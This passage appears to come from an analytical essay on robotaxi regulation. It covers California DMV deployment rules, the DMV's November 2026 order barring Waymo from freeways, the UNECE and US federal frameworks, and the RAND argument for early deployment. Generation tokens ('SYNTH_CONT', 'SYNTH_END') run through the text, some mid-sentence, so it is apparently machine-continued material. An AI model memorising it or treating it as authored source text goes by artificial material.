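| Deploy a driverless service | Another 50,000 miles, driverless | Another 500,000 miles, driverless |
| Make a major change to its service | 25,000 more test miles | 250,000 more test miles |

These distances are short. Thirty robotaxis driving as much as New York taxis would cover 50,000 miles in about nine days. At the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found, an average human driver would have an 82% chance of driving that far without a crash worth reporting to the police, and a car that crashed ten times as often would have a 13% chance. Driving the minimum distance can therefore reveal a very bad system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

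Most of the evidence has to come from the rest of the application. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must describe its safety case and supporting evidence, including the safety of its AI, its cybersecurity and its operations. It must also submit its test mileage, crash reports, and records of hard braking and of cars that got stuck. For a driverless service, it must explain what the car does if it loses its connection, which may be what stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

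The DMV can hire outside experts to review the safety case. It must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the rules don't define that phrase. Anyone can check whether a company has met the distance the state sets, but officials must make the more important judgement about which risks are unreasonable.

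The state is also changing what companies report. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters asked the agency to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, arguing that disengagement reports could include many routine events with no bearing on safety. Companies now report system failures, stuck cars and hard braking, which should be more informative than a count of every takeover.

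After deployment, seven kinds of change require a new application, including a new area, a new type of road, a different vehicle model, longer hours, and a maximum speed raised by more than 15 mph. A car approved for 45 mph could apparently go to 60 mph on the same type of road without a new application, although its kinetic energy would be 78% higher.

The list doesn't include fleet growth or software updates, so a company could grow from 50 cars to 5,000, or replace most of its driving software, without repeating this step. Leaving out routine updates is reasonable, because requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs. Leaving out fleet size is harder to justify, because a company can report it easily and it determines how many people a hidden fault could hurt.

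Robotaxi companies also answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Waymo had to file documents with the commission after the DMV approved a larger operational design domain in November 2025.

### Taking Waymo off the freeway

The DMV can restrict a fleet without ending the whole service. It can limit the number of cars, the area, the hours or the weather in which they drive, or require a person aboard. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard".

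The California DMV used this power in November 2026 to bar Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order of 11 November applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. Waymo could continue on ordinary streets. The order covers only California, but Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

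Waymo can ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV then has up to 21 days to hold one. The restriction stays in place during this time. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem. The rules don't specify how much data is enough, so the DMV faces the same difficulty as the developer in the roadworks example.

This case is strong evidence that a company's own safeguards aren't always enough. Waymo had a process for monitoring its fleet and had suspended freeway driving earlier in the year over safety concerns, Land Line reports, yet the DMV found that its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The case doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, some of whom also drive into construction zones.

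Land Line, which a truck drivers' association publishes, notes that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving crashes reported in California by 19 November. That mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet. Determining whether Waymo crashes more often than its competitors would require knowing how many miles each company drove.

Regulators can also restrict freeway driving more easily than they can impose a complete ban, like the one Cruise faced in 2023 when it lost all its driverless permits. If officials can only close a whole service, they may hesitate until someone is badly hurt.

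### The UN regulation and US federal law

A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Countries such as the United States can base their own rules on the other version, a Global Technical Regulation.

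Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before late December 2026, because the treaty that governs it gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them of its adoption.

The Global Technical Regulation requires more than a successful road test. GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS*, lists a company-wide safety management system, simulation, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft regulation relied on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

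*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how a system of this kind works. The manufacturer first decides whether its vehicle is ready for assessment, then gives the safety case to the approval authority. The authority can refuse approval before the vehicle goes on sale. But it still has to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable, as California does, and two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

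US federal law has no equivalent approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, most of which cover the vehicle itself rather than how well it drives. NHTSA encourages companies to publish a safety self-assessment, but Covington notes that this is voluntary and that the agency doesn't approve or comment on the documents. NHTSA's powers mostly apply once the cars are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes and safety defects, and the agency can investigate and seek recalls.

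This leaves the timing of each stage largely to the states and the companies. California's rules may not last in their present form. According to Covington, some of the state's requirements for equipment inside the car may conflict with federal authority. State and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules, and the Teamsters union has promised legal action.

### Does waiting cost lives?

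Even with a good process, someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. The best-known argument for moving early is RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published in 2017. Across hundreds of possible futures, they compared allowing self-driving cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all of the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, sometimes by more than half a million lives.

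Self-driving cars released early save few lives at first. If they did a tenth of all driving and had a death rate 10% lower than human drivers, they would prevent only 1% of road deaths. Most of the benefit comes later, because an early release leads people to start using the cars sooner and the software improves as the fleet gains experience.

Critics object that this assumes the benefit before anyone has shown it. In 2020, Webb and colleagues cited the RAND report and gave the likely prevention of tens of thousands of deaths a year as a major reason for rapid development. At that time, Waymo had driven 74,000 miles without a safety operator. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only death rates above about one per 25,000 miles. Waymo's later injury record suggests that the optimism was justified for Waymo, but doesn't show that it would be for another company.

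Uncertainty can reverse the result even when a car is probably safer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new car is 20% safer than human drivers, and a 20% chance that it is twice as deadly. Then the expected change in deaths is

0.8 × (−20%) + 0.2 × (+100%) = +4%.

So releasing the car everywhere would be expected to cost lives, although it would probably save them.

A staged rollout partly answers this objection, because the number of lives at stake depends on the size of the fleet. The 35,000 cars that Uber has committed to buy would drive about 2.5 billion miles a year at the New York taxi rate. At the national death rate for human drivers, about 27 people would die over that distance. A safer car would prevent about five of those deaths, while the deadlier car would cause 27 more. With 100 cars, each figure would be 350 times smaller. Waiting another year at that stage would lead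 to very few deaths, and so would starting, if the developer stops when it finds a serious fault.

The RAND argument is therefore a stronger case against demanding near-perfection from a large fleet with a good record than for expanding a fleet with hardly any record. Its 10% threshold is also almost impossible to verify in advance, because showing even a 20% improvement in the death rate takes 11 billion miles of driving. And one company's failure can delay the benefits for everyone, as Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan did.

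The objection about consent would remain even if the average benefit were certain. If deaths on a city's roads fell from 100 to 80, the 80 might include ten people whom a human driver would not have hit. Those ten never agreed to trade one risk for another, and some may never have ridden in a robotaxi.

Defenders of staged rollout can point out that nobody asks pedestrians for consent before a 17-year-old gets a driving licence. Individual consent isn't practical on a public road, so elected governments have to decide which risks are acceptable. This is a good argument when a government has examined the risk, but it is weaker when the company makes the decision and officials only learn about it.

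California falls between the two. Before deployment, a company must tell local authorities which roads its cars will use and when they will start, but the deployment rules give the city no veto. The state also gives public notice at least 30 days before it approves a driverless service. Emergency officials can order the cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. That power is meant for incidents such as fires, not for routine requests such as a school district asking to keep robotaxis off the road at pickup time.

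The rules require companies to show that they can pay for injuries their cars cause. Compensation matters because the company and its passengers get much of the benefit of an early launch while bystanders share the risk, but it can't replace giving bystanders a say in whether the launch goes ahead.

### Who should set the thresholds?

There are good reasons to let developers decide when they are ready for the next stage. They know their software better than any regulator does, and they can change their tests as soon as they learn about a new hazard. A fixed public target can also distort behavior, as California's disengagement counts did. Waymo has mostly followed its own criteria, and its crash record is better evidence for its process than the written criteria are.

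But one company's success doesn't justify trusting every company. Uber also set its own rules when it removed the second person from its cars before the Tempe crash, and Tesla began removing its monitors in Austin with a very short track record. A company that loses money on every supervised mile has an obvious reason to end supervision, though neither decision proves that the company put commercial pressure ahead of safety.

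Even people inside the industry lack an agreed standard. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testers at several companies, found that they struggled to define when a car was "safe enough" and that none reported a generally effective solution. One participant used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to decide how much overall safety was acceptable. Without a clear standard, a launch date can easily influence the decision even when everyone is acting honestly.

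Waymo's process has some protection against this. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks their work. But all of them work for Waymo, as does everyone who approves the release. An outside assessor would be more independent, but only if the company couldn't replace an assessor for giving an unwelcome answer.

Publishing the targets would help more, since anyone could then compare them with the results. A company might reasonably fear that competitors or lawyers would misuse the numbers. It could instead file them confidentially with the regulator before testing begins, along with the results that would make it stop. The regulator could check whether the company had met its own targets or changed them later. California wouldn't need a new law to try this, because the DMV can already ask an applicant for any further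 information it needs to assess safety.
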